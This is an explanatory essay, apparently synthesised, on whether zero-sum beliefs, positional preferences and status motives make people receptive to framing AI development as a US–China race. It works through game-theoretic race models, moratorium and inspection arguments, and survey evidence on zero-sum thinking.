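# Zero-sum beliefs, positional preferences and the framing of AI as a race

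## What are zero-sum beliefs and positional preferences, and how can AI be framed as a race?

Politicians, company executives and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, usually between the United States and China and sometimes between companies. A race has a winner and losers, so it is natural to judge any policy by whether it helps one's own side finish first. AI can also be described without a contest, as a technology that might cure diseases or cause a disaster, either of which could affect people everywhere, whichever country built it. Anyone who wants the public to take the dangers of AI seriously has reason to learn which description people find more convincing.

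Some people think that one side's gain must be another's loss. Some would rather be ahead of others than be better off, and some badly want others to look up to them. Each of these dispositions could make talk of winning the AI race more attractive than talk of shared benefits or shared danger. The dispositions are easy to confuse, but people who hold them respond to quite different arguments depending on which one they have.

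### A belief, a taste and a wish for an audience

A **zero-sum belief** is the belief that one party's gain must be another's loss. The name comes from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, where the players' gains and losses in a zero-sum game cancel out. *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, a review article in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, defines such beliefs as subjective and "independent of the actual distribution of resources", so a person can hold one about a situation that isn't zero-sum.

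Zero-sum beliefs are sometimes correct. *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements* (Smithson and Shou, 2016) gives the example of a cake, where a larger piece for a sibling leaves less for everyone else. Wealth, friendship and success need not work like that, although some people see them that way. AI involves goods of both kinds. Only one company can be the first to build a given system, and a chip in one country's data centre can't also be in another's. But a new antibiotic works just as well in a country that did not invent it.

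Gavrilets and Seabright (2025), in *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, leave open which outlook is accurate. Their mathematical model includes individuals who tend to see the world as zero-sum and others who tend to see it as positive-sum, meaning that everyone can gain at once. When individuals meet at random, the more accurate belief replaces the less accurate one, but a mistaken belief of either sort can survive if they mostly meet others like themselves or conform to those around them.

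A **positional preference** is a preference for having more than others, even at some cost to what one has in absolute terms. It is a taste, and can no more be false than a liking for salt. Akay, Karabulut and Terzioğlu (2019), in *Standing in Others' Shoes*, write it as a simple formula:

U = (1 − λ)Y + λ(Y − R)

Here U is how well off a person feels, Y is the amount he has, and R is the amount held by the people he compares himself with. The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0, for someone who cares only about his own amount, to 1, for someone who cares only about the gap between Y and R.

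The three economists measured λ by asking people to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild. In one society, the grandchild would earn 2,000 Turkish lira a month while others earned 2,500. In the other, the grandchild would earn 1,800 while others earned 1,500. Anyone who picks the second society gives up 200 lira a month so that the grandchild earns 300 more than others instead of 500 less, which implies a λ above 0.2 under the formula.

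A **status motive** is the wish to be recognised by others as holding a high rank. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone. They distinguish it from power because people defer to the powerful when they have to, not because they want to. They also point out that status depends on what others believe. People give it to those who seem useful to them, so someone who is confident but incompetent can have high status. By the same logic, a secret lead in AI would earn a country no status, while a convincing show of a lead might earn a good deal.

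The last two dispositions are not sharply distinct. *Striving for superiority* describes a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, in which people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. Respect seems to be one of the things people want more of than their neighbours have.

An invented example helps to pull the three apart. Suppose that two countries, Home and Rival, can either compete over AI or share the work, with these results:

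| | Home gains | Rival gains | Total | Home's lead | What Home would gain if the total were always 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 5 | 1 | 6 | +4 | 5 |
| Share | 7 | 9 | 16 | −2 | −3 |

A citizen of Home who cares only about Home's gain, and who reads the figures correctly, will want to share, since 7 is more than 5. A zero-sum believer with the same goal will want to compete, because he assumes that the total stays at 6 whatever happens, so that if Rival gains 9, Home must lose 3. He is mistaken, and should change his mind if someone convinces him of the true figures.

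A citizen with a strong positional preference correctly believes that sharing would give Home more, but he dislikes it because Rival would get even more. Under the formula above, he values competing at 5 − λ and sharing at 7 − 9λ, so he will compete whenever his λ is above one quarter. Better information about the gains from sharing won't change his choice.

The choice of a citizen who wants status depends largely on who learns the results. He could be content with the 7 if nobody abroad ever found out, but he might give up two points to be visibly in front if newspapers everywhere printed the ranking.

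People will often have both zero-sum beliefs and positional preferences, and one may contribute to the other. Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo (2022), in *If you rise, I fall*, propose that members of advantaged groups attend mainly to whether their advantage over others is growing or shrinking. They therefore predicted that these people would think an equalising policy harmed their own access to resources, even after hearing that there was more than enough for everyone. If this mechanism is real, a concern with being ahead can produce a false belief about how much is available, and that belief may be harder to correct than it seems in the example.

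### Two kinds of frame

The subject covers both people's dispositions and the messages they hear. A **relative-advantage frame** is a message in which an AI policy is judged by who ends up ahead. The most common version is the **race frame**, which presents AI development as a contest with a winner. An **absolute-outcome frame** is a message in which a policy is judged by how well or badly things turn out, regardless of who is ahead.

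Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, gave a real example of each in a 2023 essay for Time. The relative example is a worry, which she reports but does not share, that if "we" do not sprint forward, someone less responsible will, perhaps a laboratory in China that makes no effort to avoid large risks. The absolute example is a public statement signed by hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement mentions no rival and begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

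*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy, argues against the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge University project behind it, thinks nations will inevitably compete over AI, but that calling this competition an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration. Two other contributors, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, who were special envoys for the Paris AI summit, reject the race framing outright. They want AI policy to aim at real-world outcomes and public benefit, which frames AI in terms of absolute outcomes without invoking catastrophe.

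Describing AI as a race can also suit some people better than others. Grace remarks that it may not matter much to most of us whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that it might matter a lot to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune.

It is tempting to assume that the race frame always favours speed and the absolute frame always favours caution. Neither holds. Each frame has a familiar argument on both sides:

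| | Faster development | More cautious development |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative-advantage frame** | Beat China: if we slow down, they will get there first. | Keep a lead, so that there is time to test: a country well in front can afford to stop and check its systems. |
| **Absolute-outcome frame** | Cure diseases sooner: every year of delay costs the lives that AI could have saved in that year. | Avoid a catastrophe that harms everyone: a disaster would not spare the country that caused it. |

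The argument for keeping a lead is the easiest to overlook. It starts from the premise that AI is a race but is still a case for caution, because a developer that is six months ahead can use three of those months for testing and remain in front. The argument can also be used to justify racing, though, since a developer must first gain the lead, which may require speed or measures that slow the rival down. The argument about cures, conversely, is a case for haste that involves no competitor.

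Grace illustrates the argument about catastrophe with a crowd standing on thin ice. There are riches on the far shore, and everyone could reach them by stepping carefully. But one person thinks Bob might sprint, and reasons that he himself could at least sprint more carefully than Bob. If the ice breaks, they all fall in.

The frame does determine which facts are relevant. If China gave up AI, the argument for beating China would no longer hold, but the argument for developing AI to find cures sooner would be unaffected. If advanced AI were proven safe, neither argument for caution would hold, including the one that starts from a race.

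If an experiment on AI messages compares "beat China, so speed up" with "avoid catastrophe, so slow down", it changes both the frame and the policy, so researchers can't tell which one moved people. A fair test keeps the policy the same and compares frames, such as beating China with curing diseases, or keeping a lead with avoiding catastrophe. Even then, the messages may differ in emotional tone, since the prospect of a Chinese victory is threatening and the prospect of a cure is hopeful.

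Support for racing is, on its own, poor evidence of a zero-sum belief or a positional preference. Someone who says that a careful laboratory must stay ahead of a reckless one is talking about relative position, but she may want the lead only because she thinks the reckless laboratory would get everyone killed. She need not believe that one side's gain is the other's loss, or value being ahead for its own sake. Models of AI races have a separate quantity, called enmity, for how much worse a party finds a rival's safe success than its own, and her enmity could be zero.

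### How framing effects work

A **framing effect** is a change in opinion caused by which consideration a message stresses. In the usual experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, show each group a different message about the same policy, and then ask everybody the same question. Because the groups are random, any systematic difference in their answers must come from the messages. The messages can work without teaching anyone anything new. A person may already think both that China is a rival and that AI is dangerous, and the message brings one of those thoughts to mind as she answers. Framing effects turn up often in experiments. Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* combines 138 experiments on political questions, and as its title suggests, we shouldn't expect the effects to be large.

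Competition between messages is an important limit on framing effects. Respondents in a study may read only one message, but people following a political argument usually hear the other side too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of people favour faster AI development when they have read nothing, 50% after reading only a race message, 30% after reading only a catastrophe message, and 41% after reading both. A study that compares the race message with no message will report an effect of ten percentage points. One that compares the two messages with each other will report a gap of twenty points. One that compares reading both messages with reading neither will report a difference of one point. All three results are correct, but only the last resembles the effect of a debate in which people hear both arguments.

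*Complementary and competitive framing of driverless cars* (2021) found that complementary frames polarised readers' opinions, while competing frames cancelled each other's effects. Participants also read a blog post that challenged the stance of the previous one. Their attitudes were susceptible to the opposing information, though less so if they had seen competing frames. The race frame involves a foreign adversary, which driverless cars lack, so it might hold up better against competing frames than these did, but it might also do worse. Until someone tests it against a strong opposing frame, the effect of a race message that people read alone is safer to treat as an upper limit than as a forecast.

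### What the argument has to show

The suspicion that human psychology favours the race frame consists of three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next:

1. Zero-sum beliefs, positional preferences and status motives exist, in enough people and with enough strength to matter.
2. These dispositions make people more receptive to race messages about AI.
3. That receptiveness changes which policies people support.

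Questionnaires and choice tasks can show that people have zero-sum beliefs and positional preferences, but they tend to cover things like incomes and cars. Someone who wants to earn more than their neighbours may not care which country has the better AI.

Receptiveness is harder to show. The evidence for it would be that a race message persuades people with the disposition more than people without it, while an absolute-outcome message in favour of the same policy shows a smaller difference or none. Showing that race messages work on the average person isn't enough, because they might work simply by making people fear a careless or hostile rival. Showing that people with strong zero-sum beliefs favour racing isn't enough either, since they may have favoured it before anyone sent them a message.

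The effect could even be the opposite. Davidai, White and Gregorich (2022), in *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations*, found that people tend to avoid situations they see as zero-sum, including ones that are not actually zero-sum. Citizens cannot simply avoid AI as they might a bargaining game, but someone who became convinced that AI was a fight that one side must lose might conclude that the fight should end, for example through a treaty.

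A person can agree with a message that frames AI as a race without changing her views on safety tests, export controls or agreements with China. She can also accept the message and become more cautious, if she values a lead because it gives time for testing. Researchers would miss both possibilities if they asked only whether America must win the AI race. To find out whether the message changed support for policies, they have to ask about specific ones, including some that would slow AI development.

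## When does fear of a rival's lead justify racing?

Someone who wants her country to win the AI race only because she fears what a rival would do with a lead may be right. If so, telling her that everyone can gain from AI is not much use, and she is not irrational to find race messages persuasive. Before attributing the appeal of those messages to psychology, it helps to know when racing would be sensible. The answer depends mostly on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster, how much danger racing adds, and what the rival will probably do.

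### Leads that allow coercion

Scholars of international relations spent years debating a general version of this question in terms of **relative gains**, meaning how much one country gains from a deal or policy compared with another. Realists such as Kenneth Waltz and Joseph Grieco argued that states care a great deal about relative gains because no world government protects them. A trading partner that grows faster today may be a stronger enemy in twenty years, so a state may turn down a deal that would make both sides richer. Critics of realism thought that states mostly want to do well for themselves, and that cooperation fails mainly when each side suspects the other of cheating.

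The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) credits the political scientist Robert Powell with showing that both camps had stated the issue poorly. In Powell's model, states care only about what they themselves end up with, not about being ahead. They worry about a partner's gains when the partner could use those gains to take something by force. When force is too costly to use, the worry disappears.

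In the earlier invented example, sharing AI work gives Home 7 and Rival 9, while competing gives Home 5 and Rival 1. If Rival could use its two-point lead from sharing to make Home hand over three points afterwards, Home would finish with 4, less than the 5 it gets from competing. A citizen who cares only about Home's own result, and who has all the figures right, should then want to compete. He would make the same choice as someone with a positional preference, but he would prefer sharing if Rival lost the means to coerce Home.

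The number of countries matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern with relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but that its implications are very different from those scholars usually assumed. When there are many states, one that refuses a good deal because its partner would gain slightly more may fall behind all the others that accept such deals.

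AI fits the realists' case best if it is a contest between two powers in which the winner can dictate terms to the loser. Whether it is that kind of contest is a factual question. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence and brought a very sudden jump in military power, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence could defeat deterrence, because he thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even against it. If he is right, a country that came second would be poorer and less influential than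 the winner, but the winner could not dictate terms to it.

### Enmity and the temptation to cut corners

A country that fears coercion still has to weigh that risk against the danger of building AI carelessly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

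A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. The quantity e is called **enmity**. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team builds a safe AI, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to a rival's safe success.

They look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but it also raises the risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the two effects balance when s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. If that comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Higher enmity or more teams therefore means fewer precautions.

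The table shows values calculated from their formulas for μ = 1, where the weakest team can only just catch the strongest if it drops all its precautions and the strongest keeps all of its own.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
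| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The direction of these effects is informative, but the figures aren't forecasts, because a real laboratory can't trade safety for speed so smoothly. Extra information makes things worse because teams can see when cutting corners is worthwhile. Once everyone knows the ranking, the leader cuts its precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to undercut them. This happens when the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster, while one who is 0.5 ahead runs a 50% risk. This gives some support to the idea that a comfortable lead allows time for caution, although only a team that is already far in front benefits. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when capability matters a lot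 and each team knows only its own. In that case, weak teams are the ones that gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

Enmity, e, has the same effect in the model whatever its source. One person may set e high because she has good evidence that the rival government would rule the world brutally, another because he can't bear to see the rival in front, and a third because he assumes that any gain for the rival must be a loss for his own side. All three will favour fewer precautions, but only the first person's reason would still hold for someone who had looked closely at the rival's intentions and didn't care about rank.

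Even at e = 1, though, the race isn't zero-sum. With two teams, the payoffs then add up to 1 if the AI is safe and 0 if it isn't, so the expected total is the probability of avoiding disaster. Even if only one side will win, it doesn't follow that the sides have nothing to lose together.

### A worked example

For simplicity, suppose that Home and Rival can each either hold back, which means developing AI carefully, or race. If both hold back, the risk of disaster is 5% and they are equally likely to win. If only one races, the risk is 20% and the racer wins two times in three. If both race, the risk is 30% and they are again equally likely to win. These probabilities are invented, and the payoffs come from the enmity model.

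| Home | Rival | Chance of no disaster | Home's chance of being first | Home's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 95% | 1/2 | 0.95(1 − e/2) |
| Races | Holds back | 80% | 2/3 | 0.80(1 − e/3) |
| Holds back | Races | 80% | 1/3 | 0.80(1 − 2e/3) |
| Races | Races | 70% | 1/2 | 0.70(1 − e/2) |

If Rival is holding back, Home does better by racing only when

0.80 − 0.267e > 0.95 − 0.475e,

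which means that 0.208e must exceed 0.15, so e must be above about 0.72. If Rival is racing, Home does better by racing too only when

0.70 − 0.35e > 0.80 − 0.533e,

which means that 0.183e must exceed 0.10, so e must be above about 0.55.

When e is below 0.55, Home should hold back whatever Rival does, because even if Rival races, the added danger of joining in outweighs the benefit. When e is above 0.72, Home should race whatever Rival does. If Rival feels the same way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. At e = 0.9, for example, each gets 0.385 if both race and 0.52 if both hold back.

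Between the two values, the two sides are in an **assurance game** (also called a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or a coordination game), in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint and races if it expects a race. A race can start simply because both sides expect one, even if neither is greedy or hostile. The amount of trust they need to avoid a race varies a great deal within this range. At e = 0.6, Home should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that Rival will too, but at e = 0.7 it needs to be 87% sure.

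Now suppose that one-sided racing is as dangerous as mutual racing, with a 30% risk instead of 20%. Racing against a restrained rival then pays only if

0.70 − 0.233e > 0.95 − 0.475e,

so e would have to exceed 1.03. It never pays for any e up to 1, even for a country that thinks a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. But there is a catch. If Rival is already racing, the risk is 30% whatever Home does, and Home may as well improve its odds. Greater danger removes the temptation to break a truce, but also the reason for staying out of a race that has begun.

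An enmity of 0.72 places a rival's safe success almost three-quarters of the way from one's own success to disaster. If disaster means human extinction, someone with that value thinks a world the rival leads would be closer in value to extinction than to victory. People who expect permanent totalitarian rule might well agree, but those who expect to lose export markets and some prestige should not, and they are making a mistake if they favour racing on these figures.

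### Does the danger of a race make restraint rational?

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing, starting from its advocates' own premise that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, rivals will see the project as a threat to their survival and may attack data centres or chip factories before it is finished. Securing the research against spies would stop a rival from keeping up through theft, but would give it more reason to use force. A project that escaped attack could still lose control of its system, which would be stronger than the world's armies and built in a hurry. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home.

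They conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, since both would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Their claim that any non-negligible chance of these dangers is enough to create such a game seems too strong. In the worked example, a 20% risk of disaster doesn't stop a hostile country from racing. They also give their own case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than a loss of control, it will build its own, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back if inspections could bring the second figure below 10%.

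The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, take a more neutral line on AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. They give the first country to build it a payoff A and the second a smaller payoff B. If either country speeds up, both bear a shared cost c. A country that holds back while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma if

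(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and in an assurance game if c is larger. If x is one third, as in the worked example, being first rather than second must be worth more than six times the shared cost before racing pays against a restrained rival.

Abraham and colleagues assume that one country racing causes all the harm, so a second racer adds none. This is why their model has no conditions under which a country should hold back whatever its rival does. They also let the countries choose again every round until someone succeeds. Restraint is easier to sustain if success in any one round is unlikely and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats has a lot of future cooperation to lose. That incentive weakens as both sides come to believe that success is close. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise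 finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, compares building superintelligence with a complete halt. If the rival has really stopped, a country that builds alone faces a gamble between winning and doom, and should refuse it when the probability of doom exceeds

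value of winning / (value of winning + badness of doom).

The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include how bad *losing* is, because nobody loses if neither side races. In the worked example, enmity matters even when Rival holds back, since a careful Rival may still get there first. A verified halt would therefore calm the fear of Rival getting there first, which mutual caution leaves in place.

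### The self-interested case for a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a catastrophe must be before a moratorium serves each country's own interest. In their model, winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage W, and a catastrophe does damage C. A country that pauses is completely safe, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. The probability of winning depends on who is ahead and how uncertain the technology is.

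For two evenly matched countries, their formulas give these values of C, in multiples of what a safe win is worth:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two columns, the countries are in an assurance game. A pause is easier to justify when the prize for winning is smaller or a sprint is less certain to succeed.

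Suppose instead that one country leads by 0.3, twice the handicap that pausing imposes, that the winner takes all, and that uncertainty is low. The leader should pause whatever the other country does, because it would still beat a racing laggard about 82% of the time. But even when the leader pauses, the laggard will race unless a catastrophe would be nearly four times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

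They present their allowance for catastrophes worse than a safe win as a departure from the enmity model. It is really a change of scale. If catastrophe counts as 0 and a safe win as 1, their payoffs are those of the enmity model, with

e = W / (1 + C).

Making catastrophe worse has the same effect as lowering enmity. The threshold of 1.6 in the table corresponds to an enmity of about 0.39, well below the 0.72 of the worked example, largely because a racer in their model beats an equal but paused rival 82% of the time instead of two-thirds of the time. The same factors matter in both models, but the models differ in how much speed a country gains by being careless, and nobody has good evidence on that.

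Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, citing expert statements in 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the network of AI safety institutes agreed in 2024. This is the weakest part of their paper, because a government can sign a declaration of concern without giving catastrophe much weight when it decides whether to race. Rendall and colleagues note that the current Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" with little sign of concern for whether superintelligence would share human aims. Roussel and colleagues' paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

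### Leads, inspections and distrust

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known advocate of keeping a lead for the sake of safety. He also wanted the United States to use its lead to bargain for international rules. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan relies on a lot going right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and it would have to want to spend its lead on safety. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in America.

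They themselves think a race brings three dangers: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to war, because superintelligence is still hypothetical and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over data centres that look harmless. But they think a government might risk such an attack if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

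Distrust is a harder argument to answer than Aschenbrenner's plan. Hunter Ash, a race advocate quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, says that a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce and that "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." When a country can't be sure its rival has stopped, the badness of losing matters again. If the chance of doom is 20%, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good, the essay's model implies that a country should stop when it is at least 44% sure the other side has stopped. If losing is instead five times as bad as winning is good, it has to be at least 71% sure. A country can therefore agree that a mutual halt would be best and still have good reason to race if it doubts that inspectors can verify the halt.

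Katzke and Futerman think inspection could be good enough. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that rivals could see from outside, and whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into the chips could supply further evidence. They acknowledge that arms treaties often fail because inspections reveal military secrets, but they expect this to be less of a problem here because countries could keep the data centres that train superintelligence separate from those that run military AI. Their argument holds only while superintelligence needs huge, visible facilities. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would greatly weaken the case for trusting a treaty.

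They suggest that countries share safety research in the meantime, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing looks clearly right if a race is already under way, but it could backfire before one starts. In the worked example, halving every risk lowers the level of enmity at which racing against a restrained rival becomes worthwhile from 0.72 to 0.40. Two countries with an enmity of 0.6 could previously have trusted each other and faced a 5% risk. Now each will race whatever the other does, and they face a 15% risk.

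It also isn't clear that the rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is publicly behaving like a country trying to reach superintelligence first, and they see neither side imposing the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were racing. Each side may be misjudging the other, and in an assurance game such a mistake can be self-fulfilling. If Americans race because they wrongly believe that China is racing, China then has a good reason to start.

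## How common are zero-sum beliefs, and do they change behaviour?

Zero-sum beliefs could make racing attractive even where there is little reason to fear a rival. If they are common, they could help explain why talk of an AI race is so popular. But people would also have to act on these beliefs, and survey answers about winners and losers don't always predict what people do.

In the 1960s the anthropologist George Foster proposed that many societies share an "image of limited good", a belief that good things are in fixed supply. He developed the idea to explain economic beliefs and social relations in rural Mexico. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) describes people with this belief as thinking that work and trade create nothing and only move wealth from one person to another. In a small farming village, that can be close to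 the truth. Land, livestock and authority are limited, so a family with a new field has probably got it from a neighbour. But the belief can persist after the economy has begun to grow, and people may still see others' success as a threat.

### Measuring the belief

Researchers measure zero-sum beliefs by asking people how far they agree with a list of statements. Joanna Różycka-Tran, Paweł Boski and Bogdan Wojciszke published a study of 37 nations in 2015, and others have since adapted their statements. *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders* (Balietti and Marino-Fages, 2026) uses one adapted statement, "Life is like a tennis game: A person wins only when others lose". *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* describes a scale of eight such statements, including "The successes of some people are usually the failures of others". These statements are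 about life in general, so a person could agree with all of them without having an opinion about trade or China.

Chinoy and colleagues asked about particular subjects instead. They surveyed about 20,400 US residents between October 2020 and July 2023, and used four statements that people could rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

| Subject | The zero-sum statement, in brief | Party whose supporters agree more |
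|---|---|---|
| Ethnic groups | If one ethnic group gets richer, other groups pay for it. | Democrats |
| Citizenship | If non-citizens do better, American citizens pay for it. | Republicans |
| Trade | If one country makes more money, the other makes less. | Democrats |
| Income | If one income class gets wealthier, other classes pay for it. | Democrats |

Most people gave moderate answers. "Agree" was the most common response only to the income statement, and on trade people were especially likely to neither agree nor disagree. But the result depends on how researchers word the question. *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, a review by Shai Davidai and Stephanie Tepper, cites evidence that most people without a college degree think international trade is zero-sum. Mild zero-sum beliefs seem to be common and firm ones much less so, but nobody can give a single percentage.

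People who gave a zero-sum answer on one subject tended to give one on the others. The correlations between pairs of answers ranged from 0.29 to 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Chinoy and colleagues take this as evidence of a general outlook and combine the four answers into an index from 0 to 1. But the outlook accounts for only part of what people think about each subject. The most closely correlated pair of answers shares only about a third of its variation, and the least correlated pair shares less than a tenth.

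The index correlates even more weakly (0.18) with a question from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Respondents in 72 countries have placed themselves on a scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". If two measures of the same belief agree this little, a person's general score probably won't be a good predictor of whether she thinks AI is zero-sum.

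### Family history and age

Chinoy and colleagues also asked people how their household's income compared with other families', and how their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents had ranked in their own time. People whose families had moved up were slightly less zero-sum in their thinking. One step up a five-step ladder between the parents' generation and the respondent's own was associated with a score about 0.02 lower on the index, and steps up in earlier generations with similar differences. The pattern also appeared when the economists judged each generation by its occupations, a useful check because people might remember their family's past in a way that suits their outlook.

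Immigrants were less zero-sum than other Americans, and the children and grandchildren of immigrants were too, to a smaller degree. Black respondents had the highest average zero-sum score of any racial group, and those with enslaved ancestors scored higher than those without. Chinoy and colleagues point out that slavery was zero-sum, or worse, because enslavers gained at the expense of the people they enslaved. A zero-sum outlook can be a reasonable lesson from a family's experience, even if it is a poor guide to some other situations.

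In four experiments with 2,473 people, Vazquez-Olivieri, Kricheli-Katz and Keysar (2025, *Zero-sum beliefs across age and generations*) found that younger people held stronger zero-sum beliefs than older people. This was partly because older people thought more positively and saw resources as less scarce. A University of Chicago thesis, *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations* (2024), also measured executive functioning (mental skills such as planning and self-control) and found that cognitive decline did not explain the difference.

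Young people seem to think in zero-sum terms both because they are young and because they grew up in worse times. *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations* (2025) used World Values Survey answers from 207,171 people and found that people become less zero-sum as they get older, and also that today's older generation is less zero-sum than today's young one.

Chinoy and colleagues compared people from different countries, allowing for age, and found that those whose economies had grown faster during their first 20 years held less zero-sum beliefs. The effect is modest, with five percentage points of extra annual growth associated with a score about 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. This evidence that growth matters does not rule out a separate effect of age, although a summary from the American Economic Association presents growth in childhood as the explanation instead of age.

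### Why the beliefs don't belong to one party

Democrats are more zero-sum than Republicans on average, but the two groups overlap a great deal, and Republicans are more zero-sum about citizenship. In Chinoy and colleagues' survey, people who scored higher on zero-sum thinking were more likely to support two left-wing causes in America, redistribution from rich to poor and affirmative action, but also a right-wing one, tighter limits on immigration. Davidai and Tepper's review reports the opposite link with redistribution, but the survey's finding looks more reliable because the same pattern appears in the World Values Survey.

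Zero-sum beliefs can support policies of the left and the right because people who hold them can disagree about who is gaining at whose expense. One person thinks that the rich gain at the expense of the poor, another that immigrants gain at the expense of citizens. Similarly, someone with a zero-sum outlook might think that China's progress in AI must hurt America, and so favour racing. But they might equally think that AI companies are getting rich at their workers' expense, and want the government to restrain them. We couldn't tell from someone's score on a general scale of zero-sum thinking which of these views they held.

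Zero-sum beliefs may be linked to national rivalry. Chinoy and colleagues found that people with stronger zero-sum beliefs were more supportive of spending on national defence, though they leave the reason to future research. Davidai and Tepper report that countries with stronger zero-sum beliefs devote more of their budgets to the military. Neither finding shows that the beliefs are the cause. A country with a dangerous neighbour might have good reason both to arm itself and to think in terms of winners and losers.

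The survey also has some indirect evidence on whether zero-sum people like zero-sum messages. The most zero-sum quarter of Democrats were disproportionately likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2016. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that they may have been drawn to his rhetoric, which often set one group against another, including the United States against China. We would expect this if a zero-sum outlook made people receptive to talk of a race. But these voters could have had other reasons, such as their views on immigration. Among Republicans, the economists found no significant link between zero-sum scores and voting for Trump. They think party loyalty may have left little room for one.

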